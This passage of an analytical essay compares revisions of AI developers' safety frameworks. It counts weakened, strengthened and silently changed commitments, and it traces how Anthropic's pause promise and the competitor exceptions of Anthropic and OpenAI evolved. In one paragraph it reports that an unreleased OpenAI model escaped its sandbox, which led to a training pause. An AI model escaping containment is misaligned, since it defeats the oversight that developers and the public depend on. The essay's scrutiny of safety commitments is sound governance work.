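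The fifth prediction can do little to separate the explanations, because any developer, cynical or sincere, would keep an easy promise. An early sign for it comes from the White House commitments, where companies scored worst, at 17%, on protecting *model weights*, the files that contain a trained model. Strong security is expensive, but companies also have good reason not to describe it in public.

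The prediction about competitors is also weak evidence on its own. In its 2023 post introducing these policies, METR suggested that a careful developer might continue development if others were creating unacceptable risks. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own development was no longer safe. Adding a competitor exception could therefore be faithful to the original idea, though leaving out that admission would make it a looser version.

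Karnofsky's account largely fits the prediction that developers loosen burdensome commitments before they bind; he disputes only the motive. He wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", so he favors dropping promises that are very burdensome and do little good. An observer could distinguish this from ordinary cost-cutting only by checking whether the developer keeps burdensome promises that do reduce risk.

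The best of the six tests is how clearly a developer announces its changes. A developer that has learned something has good reason to explain it, as Karnofsky does in his long defence of the RSP revision, while one that wants to avoid criticism has reason to mention what it added and leave out what it removed or weakened. Such omissions can also be innocent, since, as Zhu notes, the people who write the announcements may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

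Pauses that set a company back are the clearest evidence that its concern is sincere. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August 2026. In September it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company that cared only about competition would have tried to avoid both delays.

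It is less clear that OpenAI's framework caused the August pause and the September delay. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports the September delay alongside a wider push in the industry to slow down. OpenAI might have been alarmed enough to pause even without a written commitment.

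### Predictions made after the events

Most of these predictions are not forecasts, because they were written in December 2026, after Anthropic had revised its pause commitment and Zhu had counted weakenings and strengthenings. Predictions are easy to fit to known events, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the comparison and the learning account are equally likely. If a result was 80% likely under the comparison and 40% likely under learning, seeing it moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favor of the comparison. But someone who already knows the result can usually adjust the learning account to fit it, for example by adding that the first frameworks asked too much. If the result then looks 90% likely under the comparison and 80% likely under learning, the odds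 move only to about 1.1 to 1. Several matches also can't be treated as independent evidence, because a single burst of competition could produce most of them.

Some warnings came before the main revisions. AI Safety Newsletter published *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* after the Seoul summit in 2024, and Wildeford warned in February 2025 of backtracking and a race to the bottom. Both deserve some credit, but neither specified which promises developers would loosen first or how they would announce the change.

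Other predictions that follow from the comparison are still untested. If it holds, then as the new laws take effect, developers will more often rewrite commitments they cannot keep than break them, and the six companies that signed the White House commitment will carry out the audits but rarely let the findings delay a profitable model. The comparison with climate pledges will have proved too pessimistic if auditors' findings regularly delay releases, or if developers tighten thresholds just before their own models reach them.

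## What has changed in AI safety frameworks so far

An outsider can find out whether a developer has loosened its framework only by comparing two long documents, where the important change may be from "will" to "may". Zhu made this comparison for seven developers in *Silent Revision*. The results bear on the first two predictions, that developers weaken more commitments than they strengthen and that they announce the weakenings less clearly.

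### Counting changes to commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations they had published for revisions. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had released only one labelled version each, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven yielded 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu's main results come from twelve of these pairs. Five of the remaining pairs are Anthropic revisions that came with a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

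Zhu counted individual commitments, meaning any statement that the developer "must", "will", "aims to" or "may" follow a practice. A plain description of current practice ("we test every model") counted as a commitment of the strongest kind. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that governs the same thing, then classified the commitment as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as added.

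A change had to be *material* to count, which means that it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strongly the wording binds the developer
- what the developer discloses, and to whom
- what follows from a given result

In these counts, a weakening is any loosening of a commitment, whether or not the developer had a good reason for it. If a change loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another, Zhu recorded the commitment as weakened. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts as a weakening, because such a list sets the commitment's scope. Dropping an item that follows "for example" does not count, and neither does rewording a commitment at the same strength.

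Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post. A change is *announced* if someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If a revision has A announced changes, P partially announced and S silent, then

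strict silent rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient silent rate = S / (A + P + S).

The strict rate treats a vague mention as no announcement at all, while the lenient rate gives the developer full credit for it.

Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 rows individually, had Claude models repeat the work several times, and re-examined the rows where the results differed. No other person coded the changes independently.

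### A threshold that lost its number

Between version 2.0 (February 2025) and version 3.0 (September 2025) of its safety framework, Google DeepMind removed the "2x" figure and the 2020–2024 baseline from its threshold for AI research. In a less obvious change, the threshold went from covering a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to covering only one that "has been used" in this way.

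The two passages define the same threshold, so they form a matched pair. Zhu coded the change as a weakening because the threshold had lost its numerical figure. That reason is open to challenge under Zhu's own rules, since the "2x" followed "e.g." and was only an example. But the change is material even without the lost figure, because the new version also dropped the years that fixed the baseline and the word "can". A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, met the old definition and does not clearly meet the new one.

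Readers of DeepMind's announcement of "sharpened" capability levels would have learned that the definitions had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer. Zhu therefore coded the change as partially announced, so it raises the strict rate but not the lenient one.

Other developers have also dropped numerical thresholds. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. The new version refers to risk acceptance criteria but omits that figure. Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to promise an early evaluation whenever a system's performance had grown sixfold. It has replaced this with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

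### Loosened, tightened and added commitments

The older versions in the twelve pairs contained about 540 commitments. Zhu found that 306 of these changed materially, and that developers had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306, or 75%. As a share of all the older commitments, roughly 43% loosened, 14% tightened and 43% stayed the same. Developers also added 173 new commitments.

Outright removal was fairly rare. In the eight pairs for which the developer published some account of the revision, 148 of the 187 loosened commitments remained in a weaker form, 31 were removed and 8 were moved to another document.

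The revisions differ a great deal:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, first to second draft, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
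| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

The other four pairs also had more weakenings than strengthenings: 47 to 10 in Anthropic's first revision, 17 to 7 in DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0, 9 to 4 at Microsoft and 11 to 4 at Naver.

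The three exceptions are DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and a small one by xAI. Meta's revision shows a limit of counting changes, which gives every commitment the same weight. One of its eleven weakenings concerns models that reach Meta's "high" risk threshold. The old instruction was "do not release", and to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new one is to deploy with mitigations, once Meta has strong evidence that they bring the risk down to that level. That change matters more than a typical entry in the table, but it counts as one weakening. So does a minor change by Microsoft, which now discusses improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

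New commitments are the best reason to doubt that frameworks have become weaker overall. If every new commitment counted as a tightening, tightenings would slightly outnumber loosenings, 249 to 230. That result depends on Meta, which wrote a much longer document. Without Meta, loosenings outnumber tightenings 219 to 179. A new commitment also doesn't necessarily make up for one that was loosened. Some might say only that a developer "may" do something, and a promise to publish another report does little to replace a promise about when to withhold a model.

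The rule for mixed changes, by contrast, raises the count of weakenings, because it treats every ambiguous case as one. But even if all of those cases counted as strengthenings, 58% of the changed commitments would still have weakened. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes and agreed closely with Zhu on which commitments had been loosened. Claude also doesn't seem to have favoured its maker, Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the share of changed commitments that weakened from 75% to 67%.

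### The text and the practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were already vague, so some of the later loosening removed less than the counts suggest.

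xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, which let Stelling and colleagues compare the versions closely. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to break them. By August it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also said that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, and this too became something it "may" do.

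Before version 3.0 of its framework, DeepMind said it would update its *safety case*, the argument that a model's risk is acceptable, as it tested the model further and revised its understanding of the threats. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind also replaced the three named internal councils that might review such decisions with an "appropriate governance function".

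xAI's February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the framework it published in August no longer contained them. xAI had called the February document a draft, so it had not firmly promised to keep the thresholds. Still, they can't have done much to restrain the company if it dropped them a month after its model exceeded them.

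These findings are not fully independent of Zhu's, because Zhu used several of the same changes as worked examples when setting up the coding. They are better evidence of what a typical weakening looks like than of how common weakenings are.

Stelling and colleagues also point out that a developer can change its public text without changing what it does. It might simplify the document while making its internal procedures stricter, and it may change some commitments because it found they were badly designed. Practice can also change before the text does. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs while its framework was still awaiting revision. The monitoring reportedly requires roughly 20% more computing.

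So the counts measure what developers promise and are a poor guide to how careful they are. This limitation matters less in a study of pledges, because outsiders cannot see internal procedures and a company can drop an unwritten safeguard without breaking a promise.

### Whether developers weaken more than they strengthen

Among existing commitments, cases that fit the first prediction outnumber those that don't by about three to one. The prediction holds much less clearly for frameworks as a whole, because companies have also added to them.

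The learning account predicted changes in both directions unless the first versions were too demanding. If they were, most of the loosening should come in a developer's first revision, and later revisions should be more balanced. Three developers have enough revisions for a rough check. DeepMind fits this pattern, since weakenings fell from 74% of its changes in version 3.0 to 38% in version 3.1. Anthropic doesn't fit, since weakenings made up 82% of the changes in its first revision and 93% in version 3.0. Zhu separately traced the small revision that followed and found that all four changed commitments had weakened. At xAI, the share fell from 63% to 25% and then rose to 71%, though the 25% is based on only four changes.

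This check is crude because a company can discover that a promise is unrealistic as easily from its third version as from its first. Anthropic, for example, restructured its policy in version 3.0 partly because it had concluded that some promises were unrealistic. Still, the pattern at Anthropic and xAI gives little support to the idea that developers corrected their frameworks once and then kept them stable.

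We would expect sincerely concerned developers to tighten their commitments as models became more dangerous. DeepMind's latest revision fits that, and perhaps many of the additions do too. But most changes to existing promises weakened them while models were becoming more capable. The direction of the changes therefore supports the comparison with corporate pledges, but only modestly, because honest developers who had started out too ambitious would have made much the same numbers of each kind of change.

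### Whether developers announce weakenings less clearly

Across the eight pairs with a published account, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

Zhu's counts can be broken down by the direction of the change:

| Type of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Total |
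|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore omitted weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings. When they did mention a change, they usually said so if they had tightened a commitment, but if they had loosened one they more often said only that something in the area had changed. Microsoft, for instance, described its less frequent reviews as "adjusting the update cadence".

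On the strict reading, the gap appears in seven of the eight pairs, and Anthropic's first revision shows the opposite. If direction made no difference, at least seven pairs would lean this way only about 3.5% of the time. However, several of the comparisons use very few cases, with only two strengthenings for OpenAI, and the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 was small, at 77% against 75%.

OpenAI's change log shows that these figures should not be read as a record of concealment. OpenAI stated there that persuasion would no longer fall under the framework and that nuclear and radiological risks would move to a lower tier, and it explained both changes elsewhere in the document. These were among the largest reductions in the framework's scope. The log's twelve items leave out some smaller ones. For example, OpenAI had promised in the first version to keep giving outside researchers and governments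 access to its models for testing, but the second version leaves outside testing to the company's discretion. The log also omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

A long explanation of a new framework version can still leave many changes unidentified. Stelling and colleagues compare Anthropic's version 3.0 favourably with the unexplained changes at other companies because Anthropic published extensive reasoning with it. Zhu found that this account, at more than 14,000 words, fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. Both assessments are fair, since Anthropic explained why it was loosening its commitments but did not list the ones it had loosened. DeepMind used a short list to identify 14 of the 27 changes in its version 3.1 in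 fewer than 400 words.

Redlines disclose changes more completely than written summaries do. Zhu traced the revision that followed Anthropic's version 3.0 and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it, on the strict reading, did not disclose two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

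Developers sometimes edit a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Nearly all the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling or a repaired link. The exception was Meta, which in March 2025 changed its framework to exclude models that merely match the most advanced ones.

The evidence for the second prediction depends on whether changes were coded as announced, partially announced or silent, and this is the least reliable part of the coding. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. On this question, the two additional Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes. They mostly disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced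 or partially announced, which is also the distinction on which weakenings and strengthenings differ.

Re-examining the disputed rows also cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, so that rate is not very reliable. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed but remained. The rates also depend on the unit counted. If each section of a framework counts once, and counts as announced when any change in it was announced, the strict rate falls to 49%.

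Nobody has measured how often other organisations leave changes out when they revise a standard, so 64% may be ordinary. SBTi's list of main changes also leaves out a notable loosening, the optional net zero target.

Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who describe a revision by theme can lose track of the individual commitments under each theme, which would explain why companies announce so many changes only partially. It would not explain why they announce weakened commitments less fully than other changes, though enthusiasm for the new parts might.

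The second prediction therefore holds only in a weaker form. Developers are less clear about the direction of a change when they loosen a commitment than when they tighten one, but they are not noticeably more likely to leave the change unmentioned. The learning account, which predicted that developers would explain both kinds of change equally well, fits the evidence somewhat less well, though the gap could be smaller with a different group of coders.

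OpenAI's next revision will be a better test, because Zhu's data do not include it. According to The Next Web, outside organisations are to take part in it. Both predictions will look less credible if the new version tightens most of the commitments it changes and OpenAI lists the commitments it has loosened as plainly as those it has added.

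## Promises to pause and exceptions for competitors

The most burdensome commitment in these frameworks is the *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic made one in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has since published eight further versions of the policy, so readers can trace the promise from version to version.

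### The first wording, 2023

Anthropic sorted models into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities were, and set stricter security and safety measures for each higher level. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

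Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It planned to test each model during training, at least once for every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The tests would trigger at a margin below the capabilities that worried the company. If a test triggered and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If the study confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training would resume only once the measures were in place.

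Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. It expected its main ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. Its example was an imminent global catastrophe, caused by a rogue state's reckless AI development, that AI could help prevent. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early outside review of the policy, called the exception "a narrow case".

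Ordinary competition didn't qualify for an exception. Anthropic could lower a model's level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it refused to count the effect of other companies' models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

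### A wider exception, 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, still promised to "pause training" if the company could not secure a model to the ASL-3 standard. But it made a pause less likely by allowing interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the model on an isolated network. To prepare for a pause, the company now promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

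The larger change was in a footnote to the paragraph on how Anthropic amends the policy. The company wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

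Anthropic had rejected this reasoning a year earlier, in 2023, when it assessed *absolute risk*, the danger its model would pose if no other company's models existed. The footnote instead uses *marginal risk*, the danger its model adds to the danger that already exists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies have equally capable models with weak safeguards. Either model alone would create a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe, but together they create a 5.2% chance, because attackers who can use one gain little from the other. Each company can truthfully say that fixing only its own safeguards would remove just 0.2 percentage points of risk. If both fixed theirs, nearly all of the 5.2% would disappear. A company that considers only marginal risk therefore has little reason to fix its safeguards first.

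The change log reprinted in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has eleven entries for the 2024 revision, and none mentions the wider exception.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, kept both the pause and the exception. Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy required, at a minimum, security against theft by states before Anthropic could have a model that dramatically accelerated AI development. Anthropic believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

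### Version 3.0, February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. For each dangerous ability, version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what the whole industry should do in another. Security against theft by states moved to the industry column. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects, central records of its AI development work, stronger internal testing and public reports. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

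Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving *highly capable* models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched those competitors.

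Anthropic makes no promise to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, although this is the situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. It also makes no such promise if it can't tell how careful its competitors are.

Williams and Freund note that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Its existing ASL-3 protections stay in place whatever other companies do.

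In return, Anthropic must now publish a *risk report* every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its marginal risk is low, it must compare itself with competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy changes, must then approve the report.

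Anthropic must also maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It must make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but that effort need not include delaying a model.

Anthropic has to commission a full independent review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the risk themselves. The reviewers would see a nearly complete version and publish their comments, and they could not have a financial interest in the company.

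Most of these additions concern disclosure. Anthropic might tell the public in a risk report that it considers one of its models dangerous, but outside the two situations above, it could still go ahead.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

On 2 April 2026, Anthropic added a reminder to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) changed this to a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the commitments don't cover. The statement creates no obligation, though it may reassure readers about the company's intentions.

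Version 3.2, later that month, modestly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

In May, version 3.3 made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The old threshold covered only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new one also covers weapons comparable to it. But a model now has to substitute for scarce specialists, whereas before it only had to help a weapons team significantly.

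Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, now requires Anthropic to say publicly, in general terms, when it has redacted a report. It also narrows Anthropic's promise to share the complete report internally, from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

The most consequential edits concern the threshold for automating AI research. This threshold defines a highly capable model, so it controls both of the remaining promises to delay and the mandatory outside review. In February, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two tests, either of which would be enough:

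- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI was progressing at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of that help, in a way that could lead to further acceleration.

In July, Anthropic made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that pace was 10 units a year, and that progress would now be 5 units a year without AI's contributions but is 10 with them. That could have counted as a doubling under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20.

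Anthropic openly explained that it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress might not lead to. That is reasonable, but the change also delays the point at which its remaining promises apply. In February, Anthropic had already found it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold for the same ability.

### Why Anthropic made the change

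Anthropic's main reason in the policy itself is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In the announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Studies such as its trial on biological risks helped little, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would betray the spirit of the policy.

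To illustrate how hard the safeguards were, Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that called the SL5 security standard "currently not possible". SL5 is one level above SL4, which Anthropic now recommends for the industry and which roughly matches the minimum in its old policy. The quotation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's own minimum was impossible to meet, though Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks it was impossible in the time available.

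Karnofsky's other main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is about honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, perhaps at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

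This is a good argument against letting a company judge for itself whether it must now keep a burdensome promise. It could equally support having someone else judge. Karnofsky favours outside review but thinks it is too untested to require soon, because a reviewer needs access to sensitive secrets and few suitable organisations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff.

He also disagrees with part of the official explanation. He doesn't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once all of them are careful will rarely take effect. He thinks the clauses about competitors have fairly small benefits and drawbacks.

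The old policy already had an exception, so Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place and invoked the exception when necessary. Karnofsky says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and he expected that nobody would be alarmed when the company invoked the exception. Other developers would just learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. He thought that changing the policy at the last possible moment would look even worse, and that this moment might come soon.

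### The case against the change

The critics object to the timing as well as the content. A promise to pause is easy to make while no model is near the threshold, and Anthropic withdrew this one, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels". By then, Williams and Freund note, many companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and such frameworks had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also report complaints that Anthropic had made the pause look more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

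Parts of Karnofsky's own account make it harder to see the change as a response to new information. When he first promoted these policies, he already thought that protecting models from state-backed thieves would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting that companies would "figure something out". The resistance to revising the policy surprised him. So he had learned more about the consequences of breaking the promise than about whether the safeguard was feasible.

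He also began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, with the pause intact and the statement that its safeguards were achievable. So for a year the public was reading a promise that he wanted to withdraw, and he would go on to lead its revision. One employee's opinion isn't company policy, though, and a long internal debate is normal.

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had mixed views, though their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have brought intense scrutiny. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

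They became more positive after comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which might leave it behind less careful developers. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap goals or board approval before Anthropic releases its most capable models.

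The comparison leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept a pause as the default and stated exactly what evidence about competitors would release it from the promise. Karnofsky would object that a developer often can't know how good its competitors' safeguards are. But the new clauses about competitors have the same problem, and under them not knowing favours going ahead.

The dispute returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the loss of the pause commitment in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's defence of the new policy as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had lost the company money or political support, including its backing for California's AI law, its strict biological safeguards and the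 delay of a model called Mythos. He argued that Anthropic has far more influence on other developers' safety practices if it stays at the frontier.

The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is a weaker answer to the complaint about the pause, because a company deliberately gives up flexibility when it makes a binding promise, so that others can rely on it even if its leaders later prefer to do something else.

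### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI added an exception in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that supports this comparison.

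| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows it | A reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Lower limit on safeguards | None stated | None stated | Above the rival's level |
| What the company must do | Consult governments and explain publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | Acknowledge the change and share supporting information |

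OpenAI's exception is the stricter of the two that cover ordinary rivals. It requires OpenAI to confirm what a competitor has done, while Anthropic could have acted on a prediction. It also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful company. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

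Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the exception. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If the group decides that a rival's model has already made some harm likely, it might accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never have to announce a change. Anthropic's 2023 policy expressly ruled out this kind of comparison.

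*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the time, still welcomes the exception. Its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thinks a promise to announce the change is better than none. The exception might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Karnofsky similarly argues, in support of Anthropic's new policy, that a company has less reason to hide a problem if admitting it doesn't force a pause.

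### When an exception counts as a slip

A company that uses an exception it announced at the start, under the conditions it stated, has kept its promise. For example, if a rogue state had brought the world close to catastrophe in 2024 and Anthropic had loosened its safeguards after consulting governments, that would not have been a slip. Adding or widening an exception later is a slip, because it makes the original promise conditional on something new.

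By that standard, Anthropic's promise slipped in October 2024, when it began to allow for ordinary competitors, and again in February 2026, when Anthropic removed it without meeting the condition for an exception. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Some defenders say the second change mattered less because the promise was already conditional, but Anthropic did not invoke the exception.

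OpenAI's exception is also a slip, since the company added it more than a year after publishing its first framework. It is a smaller slip because OpenAI still promises, by default, not to release High models without sufficient safeguards.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, but almost every company that makes a voluntary pledge does the same. If reserving that right excused any later change, almost no voluntary pledge could be said to have slipped.

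### Costly commitments and competitors

The third prediction was that developers loosen their most burdensome commitments first, before those commitments take effect. Anthropic's promise to pause fits the predicted timing well. The company dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the promise to be most burdensome, and kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had been able to put in place without undue burden.

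The first half of the prediction is wrong, because Anthropic loosened less demanding commitments earlier. In 2024, for example, it finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, according to its page of updates. OpenAI is a partial counterexample too. The 2025 revision of its framework retained the promise to halt development of a Critical model, although the company has been rewriting the framework since Astra reached that level.

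The learning account predicted that developers would drop whatever proved ineffective. Anthropic concluded that security against state-backed theft is too burdensome for one company to adopt while others don't, but it still recommends it for the whole industry, so it clearly hasn't judged the safeguard ineffective. Supporters of the learning account can say that Anthropic learned how heavy the burden was, but Karnofsky had foreseen much of the difficulty. The comparison with corporate pledges better explains the change to this promise.

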